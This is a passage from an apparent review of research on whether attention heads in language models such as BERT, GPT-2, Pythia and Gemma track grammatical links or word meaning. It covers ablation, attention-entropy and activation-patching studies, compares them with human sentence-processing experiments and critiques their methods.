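Their intervention was also narrower than Ryu's. They zeroed only the matrices that produce queries and keys, so a head could no longer weight words by their content but still passed on a mixture of values. In a second version, they reset those matrices to their state after the first step of training. They compared the two heads with two others from the same layer. In the larger Pythia-410M, they paired each of six selected heads with its own control from the same layer.

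In Pythia-14M, disabling the selected heads removed 21 percentage points more of the intact model's performance than disabling the controls did. With the reset matrices, the difference was 33 points. In Pythia-410M, several heads attended to the modifier even when its position or part of speech changed, which makes their attention patterns more convincing than those in the small model. But disabling them had only a tiny effect on average across layers and no detectable effect in the layer that performed best. Rivière and Trott suggest that other heads in the larger model do overlapping work.

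Matching controls by layer would improve Ryu's comparison, because each of the three selected heads in layer 0 would have a control from the same layer. But removing head (0, 10) would probably still hurt performance more than removing its control on almost any text. To detect a head like that, researchers also need to measure performance on something unrelated to plausibility, as Ryu did with Andersen's story.

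## Grammar heads tested on implausible sentences

Ryu's search started with heads that attend more to plausible nouns. McGee and Blank instead picked the heads in BERT and GPT-2 small that best match particular grammatical links, then checked whether implausible words weaken those links. A head that followed only grammar would connect "showed" with its direct object as strongly in "The guide showed the sculpture a visitor" as in "The guide showed the visitor a sculpture".

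### Encapsulation

The idea behind the experiment comes from cognitive science. In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the mind contains modules. One of the main characteristics of a module is encapsulation, meaning that outside information cannot influence how it works. An encapsulated parser would work out a sentence's structure without using the meanings of its words. People don't seem to have such a parser, because when they read a phrase like "the owner of the company that was sold yesterday", meaning guides their parsing from the earliest moments that experiments can measure.

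A head could be specialized without being encapsulated. It could link only verbs and their objects, but still link some pairs more strongly than others because of what the words mean. A high parse-matching score is evidence only of specialization.

Language models can also get grammar right in nonsense sentences. For instance, they can predict "sleep" rather than "sleeps" after "the colorless green ideas that I ate with the chair". McGee and Blank argue that this need not be a sign of encapsulation, because a system that can manage without meaning may still use it when it is available. They also cite studies in which models represented syntax less well in nonsense sentences.

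They chose to test single heads because the vectors that pass between layers combine the output of many heads, so grammar and meaning are bound to mix there. A single head produces one pattern of attention weights, which could in principle depend on grammar alone. They argue that if encapsulation exists anywhere in these models, it is most likely in the heads that best match grammatical links.

A head's input already mixes grammatical and semantic information. Suppose a head responds only to a signal that marks a noun as a direct object, and lower layers produce a weaker signal when the noun is an implausible object. The head's attention to that noun would fall in implausible sentences even though its own matrices use only grammatical information. Attention weights alone aren't enough to distinguish this head from one that responds to meaning directly.

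### The heads and the sentences

McGee and Blank scored every head on 43 types of link in parsed newspaper text, in both directions. They then chose four types for which they could write suitable test sentences and took the best head for each. The baseline in the table is a fixed-distance rule.

| Model | Link | Head | Attention runs from | Score (%) | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | direct object | 7-9 | object to verb | 86.5 | 39.8 |
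| BERT | indirect object | 6-9 | indirect object to verb | 77.1 | 46.3 |
| BERT | subject | 7-1 | subject to verb | 60.9 | 46.5 |
| BERT | object of a preposition | 7-10 | preposition to object | 82.0 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | direct object | 2-8 | object to verb | 81.6 | 40.6 |
| GPT-2 | subject | 4-3 | verb to subject | 66.9 | 48.7 |
| GPT-2 | object of a preposition | 2-0 | object to preposition | 76.6 | 34.6 |

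They left out indirect objects in GPT-2 because the same head was best for both direct and indirect objects, and because a noun's role can still be ambiguous when GPT-2 processes it. After "The guide showed the visitor", for example, "visitor" could be either kind of object.

The subject heads are the least convincing specialists. For GPT-2, choosing the word before the verb finds 48.7% of subjects. If head 4-3 got all of those right, it found only about 35% of the subjects that are further back from the verb.

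For each type of link, McGee and Blank wrote 50 pairs of sentences in which every word was a single token. They made most of the implausible versions by swapping two nouns. For example, "The surfer at the beach rescued a swimmer" became "The beach at the surfer rescued a swimmer". This made "beach" the subject and "surfer" a distractor that would make a better subject. For prepositions, they replaced one noun instead. In the version for BERT, "It was the ladder in the tree that the cat climbed up", they changed "ladder" to "simplicity" and kept "tree" as the distractor.

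The object sentences lack a true distractor. In "showed the sculpture a visitor", "sculpture" would make a plausible direct object, but it is the indirect object, so it is grammatically linked to "showed".

Because attention weights can't go below 0 or above 1, McGee and Blank transformed them before fitting a regression:

$$\text{logit}(\alpha) = \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

This transformation stretches the ends of the scale. A drop from 0.50 to 0.40 becomes a change of 0.41, while a drop from 0.02 to 0.01 becomes a change of 0.70. A strong result can therefore come from very small weights. The regression predicted the transformed weight from the sentence's plausibility and the logarithm of the changed word's frequency, usually with a separate baseline for each pair of sentences.

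### What implausibility changed

In the table, a positive t value means that attention was higher in the plausible sentences than in the implausible ones.

| Head | Correct link | Link with the distractor |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, direct object | 3.64 (p = .0007) | −0.74 (p = .47) |
| BERT, indirect object | −1.37 (p = .18) | −1.23 (p = .22) |
| BERT, subject | 5.01 (p < .0001) | −9.09 (p < .0001) |
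| BERT, object of a preposition | 8.60 (p < .0001) | −5.60 (p < .0001) |
| GPT-2, direct object | 6.35 (p < .0001) | −4.05 (p = .0002) |
| GPT-2, subject | 3.73 (p = .0005) | −11.58 (p < .0001) |
| GPT-2, object of a preposition | 2.88 (p = .006) | −1.85 (p = .07) |

Implausibility weakened the correct link in six of the seven cases. The exception was BERT's indirect-object head, where the link was slightly but not significantly stronger. Attention involving the distractor rose significantly in four cases. McGee and Blank conclude that even the heads most likely to be encapsulated are influenced by meaning.

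The distractors provide weaker evidence than the correct links. In BERT's preposition sentences, "ladder" and "tree" each get a share of the attention from "up", so when "simplicity" replaces "ladder", "tree" could gain weight just because "simplicity" gets less than "ladder" did. GPT-2's subject head has the same problem, because both nouns share the attention from "rescued".

In the other two cases where attention rose, BERT's subjects and GPT-2's direct objects, the distractor and the correct noun don't compete for the same attention, but the distractor was a different word in each version. Only GPT-2's preposition sentences avoid both problems, and they gave no significant result.

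As in Ryu's test, a head that ignored the verb could produce these results. If it always gave "surfer" more attention than "beach", its attention to the subject would fall after the swap and its attention to the distractor would rise. A preference for living things would be enough, and it would help a head find subjects in ordinary text, where subjects are often alive. "The beach at the surfer" is also an odd phrase even without a verb. Cunnings and Sturt's ratings ruled out that problem in the butler sentences, but there is no equivalent control for these sentences.

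### When the distractor gets more attention

In the implausible sentences, the direct-object heads of both models favored the distractor. "Sculpture" attended to "showed" more than "visitor" did, although "visitor" was the direct object. McGee and Blank suggest that meaning may sometimes override grammar and lead a head to represent the wrong link. They base this on average weights and report no statistical test of the difference.

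Position could explain part of the distractor's lead. In the parsed corpus, a direct object most often stands two words after its verb, as the distractor does in "showed the sculpture". The real direct object, "visitor", stands four words after the verb. A head biased towards the usual distance would favor "sculpture" whatever the word meant. In BERT, the distractor's attention didn't change significantly between plausible and implausible sentences, so it can't lead mainly because it suits the role better.

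For GPT-2, linking the distractor to the verb may not be a mistake. At "The guide showed the sculpture", the model has not yet processed "a visitor", and the sentence could easily continue "to a visitor". "Sculpture" would then be the direct object, and a purely grammatical head that predicted this continuation would link it to the verb. The ambiguity that led McGee and Blank to drop GPT-2's indirect objects therefore also affects their distractor result.

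They point out that most of their sentences are unambiguous at the point where they measure the correct link, so the heads don't need meaning to settle the structure. This is a good argument in the case of direct objects, since the real object is the last word. They acknowledge in a footnote that it doesn't cover GPT-2's subjects. For example, "The surfer at the beach rescued" could continue "by the lifeguard was grateful", which would make the surfer the person rescued.

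McGee and Blank also connect the results to noisy-channel theories of comprehension. These hold that people allow for errors in what they hear or read, and sometimes mentally correct an unlikely sentence to a likelier one. For example, "The guide showed the sculpture a visitor" makes sense with just "to" added before "a visitor". On this interpretation, a head that connects "showed" with "sculpture" as verb and object is tracking the grammar of the sentence the writer probably meant. The head would still not be encapsulated, because the correction depends on knowing what guides show to visitors.

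### Plausible or merely predictable

McGee and Blank raise a further objection to their own interpretation, which is that plausible combinations are also common ones. "Sculpture" probably appears in training data as the direct object of "showed" more often than "visitor" does, so a head could favor the familiar pair without representing what can sensibly be shown. Their frequency covariate controls for how often "simplicity" and "ladder" each occur, but not for how often each follows "climbed up".

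Plausibility and probability are hard to separate because many computational accounts estimate plausibility from probability. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) reviews models that would distinguish "using a fork" from "eating a fork" by how likely the words are to occur together, and notes that these probabilities correlate with plausibility.

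McGee and Blank propose adding sentences that are plausible but surprising, such as "the guide showed the visitor a cyanotype". (A cyanotype is a blue photographic print.) If the head responds to plausibility, "cyanotype" should attend to "showed" about as much as "sculpture" does. If it responds to predictability, "cyanotype" should behave more like "visitor". With enough such sentences, a regression could test whether plausibility predicts attention once predictability is taken into account:

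$$\text{logit}(\alpha) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{plausibility} + \beta_2\,\text{surprisal} + \beta_3\log(\text{frequency})$$

A clearly positive $\beta_1$ would support their interpretation. The plausibility values would have to come from human ratings, which they don't report for their existing sentences.

Nobody appears to have published this test. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which Blank co-wrote, cites the 2024 result as evidence that meaning influences grammatical heads, but leaves open how those heads relate to heads that identify semantic relations.

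Rare words would also cause problems. "Cyanotype" would probably take several tokens in both models, which would break the rule that every word is a single token. Rarity can also affect a model directly. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* found that models were better at ranking a possible event above an impossible one when the word for the possible event was more frequent. Typicality also affected performance, and the paper names frequency as a possible confound.

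In the rarest version of *FreqBLiMP* (2026), a BLiMP grammar test with controlled word frequencies, 86.3% of the word pairs examined never occur in COCA, a large corpus of American English, compared with 9.3% in the original test. The paper warns that rarer words also alter plausibility and how well nouns fit their verbs. Yet accuracy differed by only 2.2 percentage points between the bottom and top quarters of co-occurrence strength, while the effects of rare vocabulary on individual areas of grammar were about ten times larger. These results are for whole models rather than heads, but they suggest that a change in attention at "cyanotype" might reflect the rarity of the word itself.

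Common words in unusual combinations would be easier to interpret. An example is a guide showing visitors a bucket, which is unlikely but possible.

The predictability objection weakens the claim about meaning more than the claim about encapsulation, because a head that favors familiar word pairs is still using something besides the grammatical link. It is unclear whether the head is using knowledge of events, the frequency of word pairs, or a general preference for certain nouns.

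### Head 4-3 on both lists

GPT-2's subject head, 4-3, is also on Ryu's list of heads that prefer plausible nouns whether or not they are the verb's object. Ryu counts from zero, so this is the same head only if McGee and Blank do too. Their head numbers must start at zero because they list a head 2-0, although they describe 7-9 as the ninth head in the seventh layer. A comparison with Clark and colleagues, who count from one, indicates that their layer numbers also start at zero. Clark and colleagues' best BERT heads were 8-10 for direct objects and 8-2 for subjects, and McGee and Blank's corresponding heads are 7-9 and 7-1, one lower in both numbers. In both papers, 4-3 is therefore very likely the fourth head in GPT-2's fifth layer.

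A head can earn both labels because they rest on different comparisons. The parse-matching score compares different words in one sentence, while Ryu's score compares two nouns in the same position. The following invented weights from "rescued" would satisfy both:

| Noun | As subject | As distractor |
|---|---|---|
| surfer | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| beach | 0.40 | 0.10 |

In the plausible sentence, the head gives 0.50 of its attention to the subject, "surfer", and 0.10 to the distractor, "beach". In the implausible sentence, the roles are swapped, and the head gives 0.40 to "beach" and 0.25 to "surfer". The subject gets more attention in both sentences, so the head seems to track grammatical role. But "surfer" gets more attention than "beach" both as subject and as distractor, so the head also seems to be sensitive to plausibility.

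The real results for 4-3 have the second of these properties. Attention to the subject was higher when the subject was the plausible noun, and attention to the distractor was higher when the distractor was. Ryu looked for the same pattern in different sentences, with objects instead of subjects. The explanation may not be the same in both studies. A preference for living things could account for "surfer" and "beach", but not for the butler sentences, where all the compared nouns are inanimate.

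A subject head could also easily pass Ryu's test on the butler sentences. At "shattered", such a head should attend mainly to "butler", but attention to "butler" isn't scored, and even a tiny preference for "plate" over "letter" would earn the point.

Timkey and Linzen's finding that head 4-3 responded to number but not to meaning fits less easily. Their example, a drawer with either a handle or a knife, again has only inanimate nouns. A head that attended to nouns with typical features of subjects, such as being alive and agreeing with the verb, would fit both their results and McGee and Blank's. This wouldn't explain why the head passed the test on Ryu's sentences, unless that result came from chance or a different preference.

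The other two GPT-2 heads that responded to plausibility, 2-8 and 2-0, are not on Ryu's list. The two results are compatible, because these heads connect an object back to an earlier verb or preposition, while Ryu measured attention from a verb back to a noun. Of the three heads, only 4-3 was chosen for attention in that direction.

Labels like "subject head" also depend on how researchers choose the head. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* chose its GPT-2 subject head using its own test sentences and arrived at (2, 9) instead. More generally, a head can behave quite differently on a specific dataset than on a broad range of text, according to a description of HeadVis, a tool for visualizing heads, on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread.

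McGee and Blank don't report a comparison between their swapped sentences that would help show how much grammar contributes to 4-3's attention weights. "Surfer" is the subject in one version and the distractor in the other, with the same verb, so the difference between its two weights can't come from a fixed preference for that noun. The comparison would need a correction for distance, since the subject is four words before "rescued" and the distractor is right next to it.

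## Changing a noun's role while keeping its meaning

When McGee and Blank swapped "surfer" and "beach", they changed each noun's role but also made the sentence implausible. To isolate the effect of role, researchers need nouns that fit both roles equally well. For example, a tiger and a panther are equally plausible as the animal punching or the one being punched, so a reader can tell which is which only from the sentence's structure.

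### Who did what to whom

Denning and colleagues used such sentences to study thematic roles, the parts that nouns play in an event. The agent performs the action and the patient undergoes it. A noun's thematic role can differ from its grammatical role. In "The lawyer saved the author", the lawyer is both subject and agent. In "The author was saved by the lawyer", the author is the subject but the lawyer is still the agent.

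Their first experiment started from 94 simple sentences and compared each with altered versions. For "The lawyer saved the author", the two important ones were:

| Altered version | Agent and patient | Syntax |
|---|---|---|
| The author was saved by the lawyer | same | different |
| The author saved the lawyer | reversed | same |

Denning and colleagues used BERT, GPT-2 small, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion). They represented each sentence by the vector at its final full stop, or in BERT by the vector at a special token that opens the text. They then measured how closely the vectors of two sentences pointed in the same direction.

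In all four models, the original sentence was closer to the one with reversed roles than to the passive one with the same meaning. The share of sentence sets showing this result was highest in BERT (95% interval: 95 to 100%) and lowest in Llama 2 (77 to 91%). By contrast, 117 people rated the passive sentence as more similar to the original than the reversed one (z = 9.27).

Shared vocabulary may explain part of the models' result, since the reversed sentence has the same words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by". Word overlap evidently affects these vectors, because the reversed sentence also scored closer to the original than "The attorney rescued the writer", which keeps both the syntax and the meaning.

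### Heads that follow the agent

A model could contain information about roles that carries little weight in its summary of the whole sentence. In their second experiment, Denning and colleagues therefore looked for this information in individual layers and attention heads. They wrote 50 sets of sentences about someone giving something to someone else. Each set had 12 structures, each with both role assignments, for a total of 1,200 sentences.

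Four sentences are enough to distinguish heads with a fixed preference for one noun, heads that follow the grammatical subject, and heads that follow the agent. The table lists the person who would get more attention from the verb for each kind of head.

| Sentence | Prefers "man" | Follows subject | Follows agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man gave the woman the milk | man | man | man |
| The woman gave the man the milk | man | woman | woman |
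| The woman was given the milk by the man | man | woman | man |
| The man was given the milk by the woman | man | man | woman |

Denning and colleagues tested all 144 heads of BERT. From each sentence they took ten attention weights, covering all the links among the two people, the verb and the thing given, except those between the verb and the thing. They concatenated the weights of two sentences and trained a linear classifier to decide whether the roles were the same or reversed. They trained it on ten of the structures and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible pairs of test structures. They adjusted the significance threshold for the 144 tests.

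Many heads did better than chance. The best, head 5 in layer 11, averaged 79% accuracy and did about as well on pairs with very different structures (78%) as on pairs with similar ones (80%). Classifiers trained on whole-sentence vectors mostly scored below 60% in all four models. The accuracy of the best of these classifiers, from layer 5 of GPT-2, varied from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures were held out.

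Some of these figures are too high for the method as described. A linear classifier scores each sentence in a pair and adds the scores. If structures A and B each have role assignments 1 and 2, the matching pairs are A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, and the mismatched pairs are A1 with B2 and A2 with B1. Both groups contain the same four sentences, so their scores have the same total, and no threshold can put both matching pairs on one side and both mismatched pairs on the other. The classifier can therefore get at most three of the four pairs right, which caps accuracy at 75%.

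The cap disappears if the order of the sentences in a pair depends on their roles, for example if every mismatched pair starts with the sentence in which the man is the giver. Such an ordering, or some other undescribed step, probably made the task easier. The classifier would still have needed information about roles to succeed.

A direct comparison of the best head's weights avoids this problem. The verb attended more to the agent than to the patient (t = 13.76), and so did the word for the thing given (t = 5.18). Patients also attended to agents more than agents attended to patients (t = 7.76). These patterns held in most of the 12 structures, regardless of the agent's position in the sentence and whether it was the subject. A fixed preference for certain nouns can't explain this, and plausibility can't either, since either person could be the giver.

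The head therefore tracks part of the sentence's meaning, but a part that BERT could only have derived from grammar, so it is not clearly either grammatical or semantic. Because the head is near the top of the model, lower layers may have already used the grammar to identify the agent and marked it in a way the head can detect.

Denning and colleagues left GPT-style models out of this analysis because a word in those models can't attend to later words. In "The woman was given the milk by the man", the agent comes after the verb, so "given" can't attend to "man" in GPT-2. Several of the ten weights would be missing, and which ones would depend on the sentence's structure. A GPT-style model could still collect the information later in the sentence, but testing that would require a different set of weights. Denning and colleagues also didn't disable any heads, so we don't know whether BERT's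 predictions depend on the ones they found.

About 70% of participants rated sentences with the same roles as more similar, which is lower than the head's 79%. The comparison is rough because the participants weren't told to look for roles, whereas the classifier had thousands of labelled examples.

### A distractor that is also a subject

In Denning and colleagues' sentences, both people take part in the event that the verb describes. A distractor has no part in that event, but its role elsewhere in the sentence might make it compete. In the plate and cup sentences, the distractor always followed "with", so its role never varied.

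Van Dyke (2007), in *Interference Effects From Grammatically Unavailable Constituents During Sentence Processing*, varied both the role and the meaning of the distractor. One sentence begins "The worker was surprised that the resident" and ends "was complaining about the investigation". The words between them have four versions:

| Middle of the sentence | Distractor is a subject | Distractor could complain |
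|---|---|---|
| who was living near the dangerous warehouse | no | no |
| who was living near the dangerous neighbour | no | yes |
| who said that the warehouse was dangerous | yes | no |
| who said that the neighbour was dangerous | yes | yes |

The resident is the one complaining in every version. In the last two, the distractor is the subject of "was dangerous". Its role shouldn't matter if readers find the subject of "was complaining" by following the grammatical link. But if they search memory for any noun marked as a subject, the warehouse will match, even though a warehouse can't complain.

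Van Dyke found that subject distractors slowed reading around the verb, and distractors that suited the verb slowed it later, towards the end of the sentence. Both kinds of interference also affected people's answers to comprehension questions.

An attention head could fail in the same way. A head that connects verbs with their subjects in ordinary text may be following the link between them, or it may be attending to any noun with a "subject" feature. Both usually lead to the same noun, but they can lead to different ones when the sentence contains a second subject, as in the last two versions. A distractor like "cup" can reveal a head that relies on meaning, but not one that attends to the subject of the wrong verb.

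The evidence from readers has some weaknesses. Mertzen, Paape and colleagues (2023), in *Syntactic and semantic interference in sentence comprehension*, point out that a subject distractor adds a clause, so two clauses end just before the verb instead of one, and finishing them may take time. They also recalculated Van Dyke's estimates and found wide margins of error, with no clear sign that one kind of interference came first.

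They reused the design with new sentences and an adverb before the verb, testing 61 readers of English and 121 of German. In English, reading times at the verb were consistent with interference from both role and meaning. In German, only interference from role appeared at the verb, and interference from meaning appeared just after it. They suggest that German readers rely more on grammar at first because German marks grammar more richly.

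Readers in both languages also slowed down at the adverb, before they had seen the verb, so a search that uses the verb's cues can't have started by then. Mertzen and colleagues suggest that similar nouns may be harder to store, or that readers were already predicting the verb.

Another possibility is that a noun's meaning matters only if the noun is also a subject. Van Dyke and McElree proposed this in 2011 after finding signs of interference from meaning with subject distractors but not with non-subject distractors. Mertzen and colleagues used the published statistics to calculate the difference between the two effects. Its 95% interval ran from −64 to 122 ms, so the data don't establish whether the effects differ.

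If these sentences were used to probe attention heads, the noun's distance from the verb would change along with its role. "Warehouse" comes immediately before "was complaining" in the first version but three words before it in the third. A head that attends more to recent words would give the non-subject more weight, which could hide an effect of role. The second version also contains the string "the dangerous neighbour was complaining", which is itself a sentence, so a model might briefly treat the neighbour as the subject.

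### Attention entropy as a measure of interference

Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, introduced a way to measure interference in attention. If several nouns match what a head is looking for, its attention should be more spread out. They measured the spread with entropy:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j<i} \alpha_{ij}\log_2 \alpha_{ij}$$

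Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from word $i$ to the earlier word $j$. (The paper omits the minus sign, but every value would be negative without it.) Entropy is zero if one earlier word gets all the attention, and it rises as the weights become more equal.

The table gives three invented cases for "was complaining", along with Timkey and Linzen's relative attention, which is the subject's share of the attention to the two nouns.

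| resident | neighbour | other words (as one item) | Entropy (bits) | Relative attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.36 | 0.56 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.11 |

Entropy is the same in the first and last cases, although the head attends to the right noun in one and the wrong noun in the other. This is because entropy measures only how much the nouns compete for attention. Ryu and Lewis therefore also reported the attention weight on the subject itself.

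They tested GPT-2 on sentences from earlier reading experiments, such as "The slogan on the posters were designed to get attention". To choose a head, they parsed about 148,000 sentences and looked for heads that attend most to a verb's subject. Head (4, 3) did so for 59% of subjects, compared with 42% for a rule that always picks the previous word.

In all four sets of agreement sentences, this head had higher entropy and attended less to the subject when the distractor matched the verb in number. A matching distractor also made the verb less surprising in most of the ungrammatical sentences, by about 3 bits in the slogan set, but had essentially no effect on its surprisal in the grammatical ones. So attention can spread to a distractor without any change in how well the model predicts the verb.

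Ryu and Lewis considered whether GPT-2 had learned people's mistakes. In a sample of ungrammatical Reddit sentences with a singular subject and a plural verb, the noun between them was plural 80 times and singular 39 times. That ratio would account for about 1 of the 3 bits.

The same method did less well on reflexive pronouns, as in "The basketball coach who trained the star players usually blamed themselves". Surprisal again showed interference, but the best head for these pronouns, (1, 5), showed little or none in its attention. Ryu and Lewis suspected this head was less specialized than (4, 3). Head (1, 5) is also on Ryu's list of plausibility heads, and it may simply connect similar words regardless of their grammar.

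The way researchers combine heads also affects entropy. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* averages the attention of all heads in a layer before calculating entropy. Suppose one head attends only to "resident" and another only to "neighbour". Each has an entropy of zero, but their average has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a single head that divides its attention evenly between the two nouns.

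Spread-out attention may not be the main cause of errors, either. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) tests models' memory for letters. Sharpening the attention of the three most important heads barely improved performance, but removing information about the distractors' identities helped much more. The task doesn't involve grammar, but the result suggests that distractors can interfere through what heads copy from them, even if the heads mostly attend to the right place.

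### A network with a single head

Ryu and Lewis had to choose one head out of 144, and another head might have given a different result. Timkey and Linzen avoided this choice with their single-head recurrent network. Its head can attend to earlier words but not to the current one, because in cue-based theories a reader doesn't have to retrieve a word already in focus.

They trained 15 copies on about 103 million words of Wikipedia. All of them learned to predict the next word, and ten also learned to label each word with a detailed grammatical category. On roughly 17,000 subject–verb pairs from held-out text, the head gave the subject the most attention more often than chance, and the copies with grammatical training did so more often than the rest. Disabling attention made the network worse at predicting words but did not significantly reduce the accuracy of its grammatical labels. Tracking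 subjects with attention apparently helped with prediction but was not essential for labelling.

The main test used eight versions of each phrase about a drawer with a handle or a knife. In some versions, the verb clashed with the subject in both number and meaning, as in "The drawer with the knives really cut". In these versions, the effects of number and meaning on relative attention added together, as they did in people.

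However, the absolute values were far from human. With no matching distractor, people rejected the verb 75 to 90% of the time, but the head gave the subject only 53 to 56% of the attention it gave the two nouns. The head often spread its attention over many earlier words. People also had an advantage because they memorised the verb before reading the phrase and could compare each noun with it as they read.

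"Knife" and "handle" both follow "with", as does every other distractor in these phrases. Ryu and Lewis also varied the distractor's number but not its role. Both studies reproduce interference from number, and Timkey and Linzen also reproduce interference from meaning, but neither study tests the interference from role that Van Dyke found.

### Words or phrases in memory

A standard transformer stores one item per token, but people might store phrases instead. *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2025) compares a model of each kind by testing how well its attention entropy predicts reading times.

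For phrases they used Transformer Grammar, a model that generates a sentence together with its parse. When it reaches the end of a phrase such as "the blue bird", it combines the contents into one vector. From then on, attention can reach only that vector, not the separate words. Transformer Grammar and the ordinary transformer each had 252 million parameters and were trained on the same 42 million tokens of newspaper text.

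Raw entropy tends to rise with the number of earlier words, so Yoshida and colleagues used a version that Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler had developed in 2022:

$$\text{NAE}_i = -\frac{1}{\log_2(i-1)}\sum_{j<i} p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\sum_{m<i}\alpha_{im}}$$

The first formula divides the entropy by its largest possible value, which puts it between 0 and 1. The second rescales the weights on earlier words so that they add up to 1. They added up the scaled entropies of all the heads in the top layer, so they didn't need to find a subject head.

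The reading times came from 180 people who read ten stories one word at a time, giving about 725,000 measurements. The statistical model already included word length, word frequency and both language models' surprisal. The table shows how much adding attention entropy improved it, averaged over three trained copies of each language model.

| | Transformer Grammar | Ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|
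| Gain in log-likelihood | 96.3 | 35.2 |
| Slowdown at the word itself (ms per standard deviation) | 2.91 | 1.77 |
| Slowdown at the next word (ms per standard deviation) | 0.66 | 0.29 |

All these effects were significant in every copy, except the ordinary transformer's effect on the next word, which was significant in only one copy. The effects are small compared with an average reading time of 335 ms.

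Each model also explained some variation that the other did not. Transformer Grammar did better on several classes of verb, which require readers to retrieve subjects and objects. The ordinary transformer did better only on possessive pronouns such as "his". Yoshida and colleagues conclude that people keep two records of a sentence, one of its phrases and one of its words.

Transformer Grammar had one advantage in this comparison, because Yoshida and colleagues gave it the correct parse of every sentence, which a reader halfway through a sentence doesn't yet know. This is less of a concern because they got similar results with parses that a program had built word by word. It is also unclear how much merging each phrase into a single vector matters. A version of the model that read the same parses without merging phrases gave a gain of 86.3, compared with 96.1 for the full model, and the results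 varied widely between copies.

Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, give another reason for caution about reading times. They built memory limits into small transformers and tested whether the models' surprisal predicted reading times better. Limits that depend on the content of the words in between, as interference does, ranked first in five of six settings, but no limit was significantly better than ordinary attention in any setting.

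Storing phrases as single vectors would also change what a distractor test can measure. In the resident sentence, "the resident who was living near the dangerous neighbour" is a complete phrase before the verb. Transformer Grammar can attend to that phrase from "was complaining", but not to "neighbour" on its own. From "shattered", it could attend to "the butler with the cup" but not to "cup". The distractor could still interfere by altering the phrase's vector, but the attention weights would not reveal this interference.

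## Tracing a displaced object to its verb in newer models

Most of the evidence so far on links between verbs and displaced objects comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) looked for the heads that handle these links in Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and in Google's Gemma 3 1B and 12B. They picked heads by their effect on the model's next word, measured with activation patching, whereas the earlier studies by Ryu and by McGee and Blank had used attention weights.

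### One patching run

In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" is the displaced object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. In "The man knows that the teacher liked", the verb still needs an object, such as "her". A model that has linked "who" to "liked" should predict a full stop after the first example and an object after the second.

To test one head, take the "that" sentence as the base and the "who" sentence as the source:

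1. Run the model on the source and save the head's output at "liked".
2. Run it on the base and record the probabilities of "her" and the full stop as the next word.
3. Run the base again, but replace the head's output at "liked" with the saved one. Later layers then compute as usual.
4. Check how far the probabilities have moved towards the full stop.

If they move, the head's output at "liked" contains information from "who", since the two sentences are otherwise identical. Kumon and Yanaka repeated this for every head, for each layer's combined attention output and feed-forward block, and for the residual stream, where each layer adds its output to a word's running vector.

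Patching avoids one problem with zeroing a head, because it replaces the head's output with one that the model really produces. The timing is also better than in Ryu's experiment, because attention from "liked" can affect the choice between "her" and a full stop.

### The log-odds measure

Let $b$ be the base sentence, $y_b$ the word that should follow it ("her") and $y_s$ the word that should follow the source (the full stop). Let $p$ be a probability in the normal run and $p^*$ a probability in the patched run. The score is

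$$\text{ODDS} = \log\left(\frac{p(y_b \mid b)}{p(y_s \mid b)} \cdot \frac{p^*(y_s \mid b)}{p^*(y_b \mid b)}\right)$$

The first fraction is the probability of "her" divided by that of the full stop before the patch, and the second is the probability of the full stop divided by that of "her" afterwards. Suppose "her" has a probability of 0.20 and the full stop 0.02, and the patch changes these to 0.10 and 0.05. The fractions are 10 and 0.5, so the score is log(10 × 0.5) = log 5, or about 1.6 with natural logarithms. The patch has made the full stop five times as likely relative to "her", although "her" is still more likely. A patch with no effect scores zero.

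Kumon and Yanaka average a slightly different formula, which compares the probability of one word across both sentences. For displaced objects, the average is the same because they use every pair in both directions.

### Varied words and a test of knowledge

A head could get a high score by responding to the word "who" instead of the grammatical link. Kumon and Yanaka therefore used seven constructions with different fillers. Four of them are:

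| Construction | With a displaced object | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| embedded question | The man knows who the teacher liked (.) | The man knows that the teacher liked (her) |
| cleft | It was the man that the boss scared (.) | It was clear that the boss scared (him) |
| topicalization | Actually, the kid the guest hated (.) | Actually, the guest hated (them) |
| relative clause | The customer who the lady sounded like (.) | The customer and the lady sounded like (me) |

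They filled these templates from a vocabulary of 4,275 words and also varied the expected next word. Half the test sentences use a separate template and a vocabulary that shares no words with the other half or with the training sentences. Patching needs no training, but the split shows whether its results depend on particular words.

The relative clause is the closest match to the butler sentences, but the printed example, "The customer who the lady sounded like", has no main verb, so a full stop after it doesn't complete a sentence.

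The comparison sentences included "Paris is the capital of", which should continue with "France", and "Rome is the capital of", which should continue with "Italy". In both tasks, the model has to carry information from an early word to the last one over a similar distance, but here it also needs a fact about the world to finish the sentence. If the same heads had mattered in both tasks, they could have been moving information forward regardless of its content.

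### Three heads in the middle layers

In Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers of eight heads, heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 (layer, then head, with layers counted from zero) stood out in all the constructions with displaced objects. The capital-city sentences produced a different pattern. The three heads also had high scores on 20 embedded questions that Kumon and Yanaka took from the English Web Treebank, so the result doesn't depend entirely on artificial sentences.

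Swapping residual stream vectors between the two sentences gives consistent results. In the lowest layers, the vectors at "liked" are nearly the same in both sentences, so swapping them does little. From about layer 7, swapping them has a large effect, which suggests that the information from "who" reaches "liked" around that layer. Feed-forward blocks appear to process this information before and after it moves.

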